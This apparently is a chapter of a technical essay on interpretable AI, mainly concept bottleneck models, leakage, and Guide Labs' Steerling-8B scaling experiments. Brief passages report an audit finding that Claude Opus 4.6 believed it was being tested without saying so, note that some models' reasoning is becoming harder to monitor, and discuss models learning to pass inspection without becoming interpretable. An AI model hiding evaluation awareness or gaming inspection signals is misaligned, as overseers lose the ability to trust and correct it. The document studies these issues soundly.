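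The assistant should be trained on a task that it can't do well without learning about the network's internals, such as predicting what will happen when researchers change them. In a system that Steinhardt and his colleagues built, one part compresses a network's internal activity into a small set of active concepts. A second part receives only those concepts and must use them to predict what the network will do or answer questions about it. The concept bottleneck is in the interpreter, so the network under study keeps its full accuracy. The interpreter can also improve with more data and computation. Steinhardt considers this the approach most consistent with the bitter lesson.

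Anthropic has built an interpreter that produces ordinary text (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). It starts with two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn a list of the model's internal numbers into a description, and the second learns to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original. The descriptions became more informative as training continued in all three models the researchers tested. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

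This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could in principle end up using a private code, or the description could include a plausible falsehood that doesn't interfere with rebuilding the numbers. The researchers therefore checked their audit findings with other methods.

Rudin's main objection to explaining black boxes also applies to an interpreter. An explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation has to be wrong somewhere, and a user may not know where. An interpreter also lacks the direct control that a closed layer offers. Correcting a sentence in its description doesn't change the model unless another tool uses the correction to change the model's internal numbers.

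Anthropic's interpretability team has nevertheless moved in this direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and fully describe how they interact, but now prioritizes work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Readable text was the least restrictive constraint in the table above, and capable models are starting to work without it. Lindsey therefore sees a more urgent need to improve, test and deploy tools that monitor a model's internal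 activity directly.

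## Controlled experiments with concept bottleneck models

Theory shows that an incomplete closed layer loses information, but not whether accuracy will fall by half a percentage point or by twenty. Since 2020, researchers have measured the loss by training the same network on the same data with and without a concept layer. The case histories rarely included such a comparison.

### Knee X-rays and birds

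Koh and colleagues used two tasks: identifying 200 bird species through 112 attributes, and grading knee osteoarthritis from X-rays on a scale of 0 to 3, with 36,369 examples. The knee concepts were ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and joint space narrowing.

They trained their concept models in three ways:

- In independent training, the second half of the model learns from the true concept labels. It receives the first half's scores only when the model is in use.
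- In sequential training, the first half learns to score the concepts, and then the second half learns from those scores.
- In joint training, both halves learn together, so a wrong answer can change how the first half scores the concepts.

| Model | Knees: error in grade | Birds: wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
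| Unconstrained | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The knee figures are root-mean-square errors, so a typical prediction was off by a little under half a grade.

On the knees, the concept layer cost nothing and may have helped slightly. Radiologists use these ten features to decide the grade, so the list was close to complete. The labels also made learning faster, and a sequential model with about a quarter of the data matched the unconstrained model with all of it. Koh and colleagues worked out why for a simple case in which both steps are linear. As the training set grows,

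(excess error with concepts) / (excess error without) ≤ ((*k*/*d*)σ<sub>Y</sub>² + σ<sub>C</sub>²) / (σ<sub>Y</sub>² + σ<sub>C</sub>²).

Excess error is the error above the lowest achievable, *k* is the number of concepts, and *d* is the number of values in the input. The two σ² terms are the noise in the answers and in the concept labels. With 10 concepts, 1,000 input values and answers ten times as noisy as the concepts, the ratio is at most (0.1 + 1)/(10 + 1), or one tenth.

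On the bird dataset, the independent and sequential models made 6.5 to 6.8 percentage points more errors than the unconstrained one. The extra errors probably came from mistakes in detecting the attributes. A photograph taken from behind doesn't show the breast, for instance, so the model has to guess its colour. The narrowness of the layer didn't cause the errors, because an ordinary network without a 112-unit layer did about as well (17.3% wrong) as the unconstrained model that had one. The list of attributes was also long enough. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attributes by majority vote, and Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, note that these attributes are enough to work out the species.

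Joint training removed almost two thirds of the gap. Koh and colleagues say this is because the model was free to change its concepts to predict the answer better. The jointly trained model's concept scores were wrong slightly less often than those of the other two models (3.1% against 3.4%), so comparing them with the labels would not have revealed the change.

A concept layer can also protect a model from misleading data. In another experiment, the researchers cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, such as a forest path. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The unconstrained model got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint model 48.2%. Many species share an attribute like black wings, so the training photographs showed that attribute against many backgrounds, and its detector was less likely to rely on any one of them.

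### Correcting the concepts

To simulate help from an expert, Koh and colleagues replaced some of the predicted concepts with the true labels. In the knee model, replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after several groups of attributes were corrected. The bird results are optimistic because the simulation assumes that the expert never makes a mistake and that all birds of a species look alike.

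The models that were most accurate on their own were not the best at using corrections. On the knee X-rays, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected. One joint model had a weight on the concept labels, λ, of only 0.01. Replacing its concept scores with the true values slightly increased its error, so its second half must have been using something in the scores besides the concepts.

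### How a concept score can carry the answer

This is leakage, and a small example shows why training produces it. Suppose a model must distinguish crows from ravens, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true concept label is always 1 and gives no information about the species. With that label alone, the best achievable loss is one bit.

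Now suppose the first half gives crows a score of 0.97 and ravens a score of 0.93. If someone rounds the scores to yes or no, the concept is right every time. But the second half can compute

*z* = 100 × (score − 0.95),

which is +2 for crows and −2 for ravens. The usual formula for turning *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>), then gives the right species 88%, and the loss falls to 0.18 bits.

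Scores of 0.97 and 0.93 instead of 1 increase the concept error by an average of 0.07 bits. With a λ of 0.01, the value used in the joint bird model, this adds less than 0.001 to the total training loss, while the error on the answer falls by 0.82.

Leakage can also cause a correct intervention to produce a wrong answer. If a user confirms that a raven's wings are black by setting the score to 1, *z* becomes +5 and the model assigns a 99% probability to crow.

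Espinosa Zarlenga argued that leakage is harmless under the two conditions described earlier, sufficiency and localization. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved that these conditions are not enough. They constructed cases in which correcting a concept does arbitrarily large harm, even though localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely.

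Verghese and colleagues are more concerned about partial corrections, since a user will rarely check hundreds of concepts. Suppose a knee model adds two scores, rating bone spurs one grade too high and joint narrowing one grade too low. The errors cancel, so a radiologist who corrects only the bone spurs makes the total wrong. The penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga proposed applies only when every concept is correct, so it doesn't reliably prevent this. Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the loss. With both penalties, corrections did harm much less often, the harm was smaller, and the models stayed about as accurate.

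Researchers measure leakage in several ways, all imperfect. One compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the answer with how much its true value reveals. In the example, the difference is a full bit. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies this measure to four designs and reports an average of 0.05 for a standard concept bottleneck model and 0.10 for a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of one. This fits the warning in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that richer representations tend to leak more. Another of the four designs scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so leakage would not improve its predictions.

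### Longer lists and random words

Parisini and colleagues describe two ways to deal with missing concepts. One is to add an unnamed channel, as an open layer does, and the other is to improve the list of concepts. Many designs since 2020 take the second approach, usually by having a language model write a much longer list.

This approach lost little accuracy. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) compared a label-free model of this kind with the unconstrained network it came from. The label-free model identified 74.4% of birds, compared with 76.7% for the network, and 78.1% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 80.9%. But an average of 4,238 concepts influenced each ImageNet prediction, far too many for anyone to read. Some concepts also described things a photograph can't show. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic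 Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model's list of concepts for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch".

The concept scores often didn't match their names either. Debole and colleagues gave several models the same list of concepts but took the labels from people for one model and from AI systems for the others. The models also differed in design, so the labels may not account for every difference in their results. On the birds, the model with human labels scored 0.69 out of 1 for its answers and 0.91 for its concepts. A label-free model scored 0.68 and 0.25, so comparing only the answers would have missed the large difference in concept scores.

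The same researchers measured leakage, on a scale from 0 to 1, by taking the concepts whose true values reveal least about the answer and checking whether the model's scores for them reveal more than the true values do. When models predicted gender from photographs of celebrities, leakage was 0.41 with human labels and as high as 0.92 in a model with labels from an automatic object detector. On the birds, leakage was only 0.01 for the label-free model, despite its poor concepts. The true bird attributes already identify the species, so the model's scores can hardly reveal more than they do, which keeps the measured leakage low.

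The strongest evidence that accuracy can be independent of meaning comes from experiments with random words. De Santis and colleagues describe earlier studies in which replacing a list of sensible concepts with random words left accuracy almost unchanged. This is possible because scores for random words can preserve the information in the network's features. Suppose a trained network describes an image with two numbers, 3 and 1. The score for "telescope" is their sum, 4, and the score for "porridge" is their difference, 2. Half of 4 + 2 is 3, and half of 4 − 2 is 1, so a final step that only takes weighted sums can recover both original numbers and classify the image exactly as the network would. No accuracy need be lost if there are as many random words as network features, and the studies found that about half as many can be enough.

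Careless labelling can have the same effect with very few concepts. To save work, the VLG-CBM method looked for each concept only in photographs of the classes that a language model had linked to it. When De Santis and colleagues gave it random words, it matched the unconstrained network's accuracy on the birds while using only one or two concepts per prediction. If the label "porridge" can be positive only for goldfinches, learning to detect porridge is nearly the same as learning to detect goldfinches. When they labelled every concept across all the photographs, accuracy dropped substantially for both random and real concepts.

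### Limiting how many concepts may count

If leakage depends on adding up many small contributions, limiting their number should reduce it. One way is to limit the number of nonzero weights for each class. De Santis and colleagues instead count how many concepts are needed to reach 95% of the total contribution to a decision. If five concepts contribute 50%, 30%, 15%, 3% and 2%, the first three add up to 95%, so the count is three.

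In their own model, real concepts gave clearly higher accuracy than random words on the bird dataset when an average of three to five concepts were active. With an average of ten or more, the two were about equally accurate. Schrodi and colleagues found the same pattern on three datasets. As they allowed fewer concepts to be active, accuracy fell quickly with random concepts but stayed high with real ones.

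The table gives accuracy when an average of five concepts account for 95% of a decision, as De Santis and colleagues measured it.

| Model | Who chose the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Nobody | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| Label-free | A language model | 58.1% | 61.4% | 62.2% |
| VLG-CBM, with every concept labelled across all photographs | A language model | 69.1% | 64.6% | Too costly to run |
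| M-CBM, their own model | The network | 73.7% | 72.8% | 72.2% |

The label-free model's gap on the birds is almost 19 points here, compared with about 2 in the tests by Schrodi and colleagues, which set no such limit. Leakage does not explain all of the difference, because five concepts also carry less legitimate information than hundreds. But a reader who can follow only about five concepts would be using a model with 58% accuracy, however well the unlimited version scores.

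Even these figures overstate how well the concept models perform. Random words under the same limit still did much better than guessing, so some leakage remains, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without it.

### Concepts found in the network

M-CBM did best because it started from distinctions the network had already learned. De Santis and colleagues built it in four steps:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's features as a longer list of units, only a few of which are active for any one image. Ideally each unit responds to one thing.
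2. They showed GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activated a unit and ten that didn't, and had it name the difference. It was not allowed to use the name of a class.
3. GPT-4.1 then marked each named concept as present or absent in about 1,000 images.
4. They trained a new concept layer on those labels, followed by a simple weighted sum.

The third step matters because a unit's name is only a guess about what it detects. Training a new detector on the labels brings it closer to what the name means, whereas reusing the original unit would keep whatever it responded to before. The resulting scores agreed with GPT-4.1's labels far better than VLG-CBM's scores agreed with the labels from its own detector. This is evidence that the network can learn these concepts, but not that GPT-4.1 labelled them correctly.

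Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $420 for ImageNet's 2,648 concepts. In 2009, attribute researchers paid nearly $5,000 for about 125,000 labels of faces, and this method produced around twenty times as many labels. The cost of labour is therefore no longer a serious objection to concept lists, at least for things that a language model can recognise.

Schrodi and colleagues also took their concepts from a trained network and let each image activate only the concepts that matched it best. Their model reached 79.3% on ImageNet with an average of 42 active concepts, 1.6 points below the original network. They represented the concepts with example images because automatically generated names were often poor, especially for abstract patterns.

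*AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest gaps. Its method first trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, on a network's features. It then adds concepts one at a time, each chosen to help explain the cases where the concept model and the teacher disagree most. Over six image datasets, this took an average of 145 concepts and left the concept model 0.4 points behind the teacher. On a set of news articles, it came within 0.2 points with about 94 concepts. The model can also stop early on easy cases, as when it used two concepts to reach at least 90% confidence that an image showed a gorilla.

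This is impressive compression, but the teacher is a modest baseline. It is a small classifier that receives a single averaged description of the image, while the concepts respond to individual patches, so the concept model may have information that the teacher lacks. The method also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises huskies by the snow, the procedure will search for a concept that responds to snow. Stammer and colleagues reply that a person can notice the problem by checking a few dozen names, which is realistic, unlike checking 4,238.

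### How much accuracy came from specifying less

The bird results allow a rough answer, because three of the models that Schrodi and colleagues compared were built on the same frozen network, meaning one whose features no longer change. The network itself reached 76.7% accuracy. The model using human-labelled attributes reached 60.1%, the one using a language model's list reached 74.4%, and the one using concepts from the network reached 75.0%. On these figures, replacing the human-labelled attributes recovered about nine tenths of the lost accuracy.

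Tests on a frozen network overstate how much accuracy is lost by using human concepts, because a frozen network can't learn to detect an attribute that its earlier training ignored, and ordinary training doesn't organize a network's features around human lists. When Koh and colleagues tried to predict the 112 attributes from the features of an unconstrained model, they got 9.3% of them wrong, nearly three times the error of a model trained to detect them. When they trained the whole network on the human list, it was 6.5 percentage points less accurate at identifying birds than the unconstrained model. The gap shrank to 2.4 points when errors in identifying birds were also used to adjust the attribute scores during training.

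Letting training determine either what the scores contained or which concepts were on the list recovered accuracy, but both changes gave people less control, as Sutton would expect. Without the preset list, however, the remaining loss was fairly small, 3 to 7 points in the table above, even though each decision still depended mainly on about five named concepts. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against choosing the layer's content in advance than against requiring the layer to be readable.

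When the network supplies the list of concepts, people can also lose the ability to check and correct them. A hospital may need a model that uses the features its radiologists record, but a discovered list might contain a texture that predicts the diagnosis equally well and that no radiologist knows how to judge. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, found that concept models often keep their accuracy by using concepts that distinguish the classes but are wrong for the image. They propose scoring models jointly on accuracy, how few concepts they use, and how many of those concepts are really present. Ordinary concept accuracy can't replace this last measure, because if 5 of 100 attributes apply to a bird, a detector that always answers "no" is 95% accurate.

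### Small datasets and borrowed networks

All of these networks did much of their learning before researchers added a concept layer. The 2025 and 2026 studies mostly put new labels on the features of a trained network, and even Koh and colleagues started from networks that others had trained on general photographs. The results show that researchers can add a concept layer to a capable network with a modest loss of performance. They leave open whether a network would have become as capable if it had learned through the layer from the beginning, which is when a fixed list of concepts is most likely to limit it.

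The tasks were small too. The bird set has about 6,000 training photographs and the skin set about 10,000. ImageNet, the largest, has 1.3 million, but each answer is one of 1,000 fixed categories, and a short list of concepts can do much to separate them. The text tasks in *AnyBottle* were to sort news articles by topic and to label the role of each sentence in a medical abstract, which requires far fewer distinctions than writing the abstract.

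### Whether the concepts help people decide

A concept layer might justify losing a few points of accuracy if it helped people notice the model's mistakes. Few studies had tested this properly before *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 705 people. In one, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart, using concepts such as "striped chest". Each person judged ten items, of which the model classified eight correctly. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four levels of support.

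| Support | Emails: people's accuracy | Sparrows: people's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| The answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

The concepts added two to four points to the benefit of the answer alone, but this difference was not statistically significant in either experiment. People with concepts also did only slightly better than the model would have done by itself, at 80%.

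Some of the detailed results are more encouraging. When the model was wrong about an email, people who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. In the sparrow experiment, people changed 33% of the concepts that the model had got wrong and only 5% of those it had got right, so they mostly used the controls as designers intend. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised accuracy on the sparrows to 86%, significantly higher than for people who saw only the answer. Those who used the controls may simply have been more careful, although Bogani and colleagues point out that excluding the non-users made no difference for the emails.

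The paper concludes that concepts help when a task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to see, and people actually use them. "Striped chest" is easier to see than "time pressure", and changing concepts improved people's judgements of sparrows but not of emails.

The comparison also favored concept layers because everyone who received help got it from the same model. The group without concepts never had the more accurate unconstrained model that a real buyer could choose instead. If that model were 3 to 7 percentage points more accurate, as in the tests with about five concepts per decision, its advantage could cancel the 2 to 4 points that people gained from seeing the concepts.

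## Scaling experiments with language models

The experiments with images tested each concept layer on only one size of network, usually after the network had done most of its learning. They can't show whether the layer reduces performance more in larger models, as premise 4 predicts. In the largest experiment on that question, Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, trained dozens of models of different sizes with and without a concept layer. It then used the layer in Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. According to Guide Labs' June announcement, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the loss in performance is "a fixed offset, not a growing tax". That would refute premise 4 if the layer limited what the model could use, but Steerling's layer is open, so it limits the model very little.

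### How Steerling-8B works

A language model turns the text it has so far into a list of numbers, its internal state, and uses that state to score every token (a word or part of a word) it could write. Steerling's state has 4,096 numbers. The technical report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes a concept module between the last layer of the network and this scoring step. The module rewrites the state *h* as a sum of three parts:

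*h̄* = *k̂* + *û* + *ε*

- *k̂* comes from 33,732 named concepts. Each has its own list of 4,096 numbers, which the module multiplies by the probability that the concept is present. It then adds the results together.
- *û* comes from 101,196 discovered concepts, three times as many. The module combines them in the same way, but training determines what they stand for.
- *ε* is the residual, or whatever the other two parts leave out of *h*.

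The scoring step only multiplies and adds, so each token's score is also a sum of contributions from the named concepts, the discovered concepts and the residual. If "goalkeeper" scores 10, these might contribute 2, 5 and 3. The named part is itself a sum of contributions from individual concepts, such as "football" and "sports journalism". In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 discovered concepts contribute to the scores at any position.

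The list of named concepts is fixed before training but not hand-specified, as in label-free concept bottleneck models. A language model attached about 500 million short tags to a sample of the training text, and software grouped the tags into concepts. A second model then labelled about 11 billion passages with these concepts. To check the names, the researchers chose 100 concepts and gave people the words most typical of each. In 55% of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept. Other raters then rated how well the names fitted the words, giving the machine's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 and human-written names 3.50.

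Training adds up four losses:

1. The language loss measures how well the model restores tokens that the researchers have hidden. Steerling is a diffusion model, which writes by filling in blocks of 64 hidden tokens in any order.
2. The concept loss compares the named concepts with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so the model combines its probabilities for the individual tokens. If three tokens give "football" probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability for the passage is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.64.
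3. The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to rebuild the part of *h* that the correct named concepts leave out.
4. The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts, so that they don't duplicate each other.

The last two losses adjust only the discovered concepts, while the rest of the network learns only from the language and concept losses. During training, the researchers switched the residual off at random and often replaced the model's concept predictions with the correct labels. Both techniques push the model to use its concepts.

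### The scaling sweep

Madsen and colleagues compared four families of models: ordinary models that write one token at a time from left to right, diffusion models, and a version of each with the concept module. They trained each family at four computation budgets, using four to six model sizes per budget. Smaller models received more text so that all runs at a given budget used about the same computation. They estimated the lowest loss achievable at each budget, then fitted a power law to each family's four results, in which loss is proportional to computation raised to a negative exponent. They also fitted a formula with a floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The table gives losses in nats, a unit equal to about 1.44 bits.

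| Family | Exponent for loss | Fall in loss from 10 times the computation | Estimated floor, with 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | −0.060 | 13% | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Left-to-right with concepts | −0.070 | 15% | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11% | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15% | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The exponents imply that the models with concepts improve faster in both pairs, so they would overtake the unconstrained models if the curves continued. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the list of concepts being the same length at every size, which means the module takes up a large share of a small model's parameters. It accounts for about 89% of the parameters when the rest of the network has 10 million, but only 4% in Steerling-8B, and it would account for less than 1% in the largest models. Concept labels might instead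 help a language model learn, as they did with the knee X-rays, but the parameter share is a simpler explanation.

This explanation is plausible, but it makes the sweep a weak test of premise 4. If the module's burden shrinks as models grow while some other drawback slowly increases, the two effects can cancel over the range tested. The estimated floors are also inconclusive. They are lower for the models with concepts, the opposite of what premise 2 predicts, but the intervals are wide enough that the floor could instead be higher.

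The module's share of the parameters also shrinks only if the list of concepts stays the same length. Madsen and colleagues want to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept needs two vectors of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one to represent it, so a million of them would take about 8 billion parameters, as many as Steerling has in total. The company could compress these vectors, as it already does for the discovered concepts.

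The models with and without concepts also had partly different compute budgets. The unconstrained models used between 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>20</sup> arithmetic operations, and the models with concepts used between 10<sup>19</sup> and about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The researchers raised the budgets for the models with concepts because the concept module dominated the smallest of them. The two ranges overlap by a factor of only about ten. Together they span a factor of about 50, although Guide Labs describes the sweep as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, 760 times the largest budget for an unconstrained model.

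Even a small gap in loss can take a lot of computation to close, because loss falls so slowly as computation increases. With an exponent of −0.060, an unconstrained model needs about 28% less computation to reach a loss 2% higher, and less than half the computation to reach a loss 5% higher. If both loss curves are approaching a floor, a constant gap between them can correspond to a growing multiple of computation.

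Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, reported an earlier comparison that was better designed in one respect, because every model with concepts had a direct counterpart without them. For each kind of model, they trained networks of three sizes, each with and without the module. Average scores on five standard tests were almost the same within each pair. But Madsen and colleagues later warned that models of around a billion parameters score too close to random on such tests to distinguish one design from another, so some of this agreement may only reflect the tests' insensitivity.

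Guide Labs reports no unconstrained 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same text to compare with Steerling-8B, and the largest network in the sweep had about 5 billion parameters. The company forecast Steerling's loss from the smaller models with concepts, predicting 2.61. The actual loss was 2.72, which means that, on average, the model gave the correct token about 10% less probability than the forecast implied. The forecast was reasonable for an extrapolation that far, but it only covers how models with concepts improve with scale and doesn't show how much better they would be without the module.

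The fitted floor for unconstrained diffusion models is a rough substitute for the missing comparison, because its interval starts at 1.95 and Steerling was trained on a different mixture of text. If the floor is 2.66, as fitted, no amount of computation would put an unconstrained model more than 0.06 ahead of Steerling. A company or a well-funded laboratory could afford to train a proper counterpart. Steerling's main training run took about 161,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $160,000 to $320,000 at a rental price of $1 to $2 an hour.

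### What happens without the residual

The residual makes the three parts add up exactly to the original state, so *h̄* = *h*. Deleting the module from the finished model would not change its answers. The module can affect performance only by changing training, so in theory we should expect it to reduce performance slightly at every model size.

Madsen and colleagues also trained a model of about a billion parameters without the residual. Its loss was higher from the start and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings for a short passage, its accuracy levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the version with the residual. Guessing would score 0.25, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. The researchers kept the residual partly because they didn't know how this gap would compound at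 larger scale, the question at issue in premise 4.

Even this model was not strictly closed, because it could still use the discovered concepts. A layer with only the 33,732 named concepts would probably have done more damage. Guide Labs does not report testing one. However, the experiment it did run may overstate the damage from removing the residual. To save memory, Guide Labs had compressed the discovered concepts so that together they could vary in only 256 independent directions, while the model's state had 2,304. Some of the damage may have come from this compression, which has nothing to do with legibility.

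The company's other results on the residual are hard to reconcile. The design that Ismail and colleagues described in December 2025 had no residual, yet they reported only a small, constant performance penalty. In February 2026, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* reported that removing the residual from the trained 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several tests. The model was trained with the residual randomly removed some of the time, so it may have relied on the residual more during training than afterwards. If so, an open layer could be partly closed after training. To test this, researchers would have to measure the loss on ordinary text as well as scores on multiple-choice tests.

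Guide Labs' main evidence that Steerling uses its concepts is a measure called concept contribution:

(|named| + |discovered|) / (|named| + |discovered| + |residual|)

Each term is the absolute size of that part's contribution to a token's score. Steerling averaged 0.876 after its second stage of training. The measure counts discovered concepts as well as named ones, so this average doesn't mean that named concepts explain 88% of the output. For example, if named concepts contribute 1, discovered concepts 8 and the residual 1, the measure is 0.9, but only a tenth of the total comes from concepts whose meanings people chose in advance.

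Ignoring the signs can also make the residual look less important than it is. Suppose the named concepts contribute 6, the discovered ones −5 and the residual 1. The measure is 11/12, or about 0.92, even though the residual supplies half of the final score of 2. An auditor would learn more from a figure for the named concepts alone, and from a test of how often the model's choice of token changes when the discovered concepts and the residual are removed.

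### Comparison with other models

Guide Labs had no unconstrained counterpart to Steerling, so it compared the model with six open models of similar size released between 2023 and 2025. Training these models took 2 to 16 times as much computation as training Steerling. Steerling averaged 51.6% over seven tests, compared with 57.8% for the other models. It beat two of the three models trained with about twice its computation.

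| Model | Computation relative to Steerling | Average of all seven tests | Average without the two maths tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6% | 61.8% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | About 2 | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3% | 64.3% |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8% | 66.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3% | 76.9% |
| Gemma 7B | About 5 | 60.4% | 70.4% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | About 16 | 60.0% | 71.1% |

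Steerling's lead over LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from maths. Without the two maths tests, its average is the lowest in the table. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 14.0% to 44.4% during a short second stage of training that included much more maths. The choice of training text therefore probably affected this comparison more than the concept module did.

LLaDA, the most similar of the six because it is also a diffusion model, scored ten points higher with about twice the computation. The gap was wider after Guide Labs and the other developers trained their models to follow instructions. Steerling averaged 33.6% on six tests, about a quarter below the average of the five models in that comparison. Differences in data, computation and training could explain all of this, or the module could be responsible for some of it. The scores show that a model with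 an open concept layer can be useful, but they don't measure how much the layer affects performance.

### Whether the concepts keep their meaning

Besides concept contribution, Guide Labs measured how well the model detected named concepts, how independent the named and discovered parts were, and how well each named concept matched its label. To measure how well a concept matched its label, Guide Labs listed the tokens that the concept made more likely and had a language model rate from 1 to 5 how well they fitted the label. A concept labeled "academic publishers" should get a high rating if it makes "ISBN" and "paperback" more likely.

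All four measures improved with computation. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) also reports that larger models were better at detecting concepts and separating the two parts, and that more training text mainly improved the match with the labels. This is evidence that larger models need not drift away from human concepts, at least when training keeps rewarding them for predicting labels.

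Steerling's concept loss of 0.002 is less informative than it looks, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any given passage. If ten apply on average, a detector that gave every concept the same small probability regardless of the text would have a loss of about 0.003. A better figure, from the February release, is that the model ranks a passage containing a concept above one without it 96.2% of the time.

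Guide Labs reports that the named and discovered parts of Steerling were more independent than the company had forecast from its smaller models. That is true of the forecast based on computation alone, which predicted a penalty of 2.16 (lower is better), while the actual penalty was 1.55. But the company's more detailed forecast, which treats model size and training data separately, predicted 0.62, so Steerling did much worse than that forecast.

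A test on a billion-parameter model showed that a concept can lose its meaning without the model becoming less capable. Early in training, the researchers gave the scoring step the correct concept labels instead of the model's own predictions. In one version they later did this only half the time, and in the other they phased it out. The two versions were equally good at predicting text and answering questions. But the match between concepts and labels rose to about 3.7 in the first version and stalled near 2.6 in the second, where many of the tokens that a concept promoted had little to do with its name.

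This resembles leakage in image models. A developer who looked only at performance would have no reason to prefer the first version, and could ship the second without noticing that its labels were unreliable. Encouragingly, keeping the labels meaningful did not measurably reduce performance. Once the concepts were established, the researchers could also phase out the correct labels in the second stage of training, and the match held at 3.77.

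### Problems that appeared at full size

Steerling's main training run had several problems that small experiments had not predicted. The researchers hid more of the text as training went on, because this had given slightly better results in a billion-parameter model. In the full run, scores on two tests began to fall around the halfway point, and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, dropped by about a quarter from its peak. In the last third of the run, the named and discovered concepts also began to carry overlapping information. Madsen and colleagues attribute this overlap to hiding so much of the text while also using the correct labels less.

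The model from the finished run was also hard to steer. Steering means adding a concept's list of numbers to the model's internal state to make it write about that concept. About a third of the less common concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. In a test on 72 concepts, another language model rated the results from 0 to 2. Steering made the concept appear more strongly than naming it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91), but made the writing much worse (0.97 against 1.59).

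A second stage of training on 150 billion tokens repaired much of this. The researchers went back to hiding text evenly, added mathematics and code, and trained the model to respond when someone added a concept. MMLU rose from 29.8% to 46.4%, and the combined score for steering rose from 1.02 to 1.15, about what the earlier model had scored through prompting, which needs no concept layer. When the researchers then trained the model to follow instructions, the penalty for overlap between named and discovered concepts nearly doubled, to 2.86.

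Most of these were ordinary engineering mistakes, and the masking schedule would have hurt a diffusion model without concepts too. They matter here because a result from a billion-parameter model did not hold at eight billion. The claim that the module's overhead stays fixed requires extrapolating much further, to models far larger than Steerling.

### Criticism and replication

There has been little outside discussion of Steerling. A forum post also titled *Steerling-8B*, written before the June report, argues that rewarding a model for matching labelled concepts is a form of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signal people use to inspect it. This can teach the model to pass the inspection instead of becoming easier to understand. The writer worried that the concepts might look right without affecting the model's decisions.

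The design answers part of this objection. A concept's contribution is part of the token's score, so removing it changes the score by a known amount, as long as the residual stays fixed. If the software recalculated the residual afterwards, the residual would absorb the change and the score would stay the same.

A more serious limitation is that the module comes after all 32 layers of the network, when most of the computation is done. A concept layer in that position could show that a concept such as "respiratory disease" raised the score of the word "pneumonia", but not how the network got from the patient's symptoms to that concept. MYCIN could explain such steps by printing its rules.

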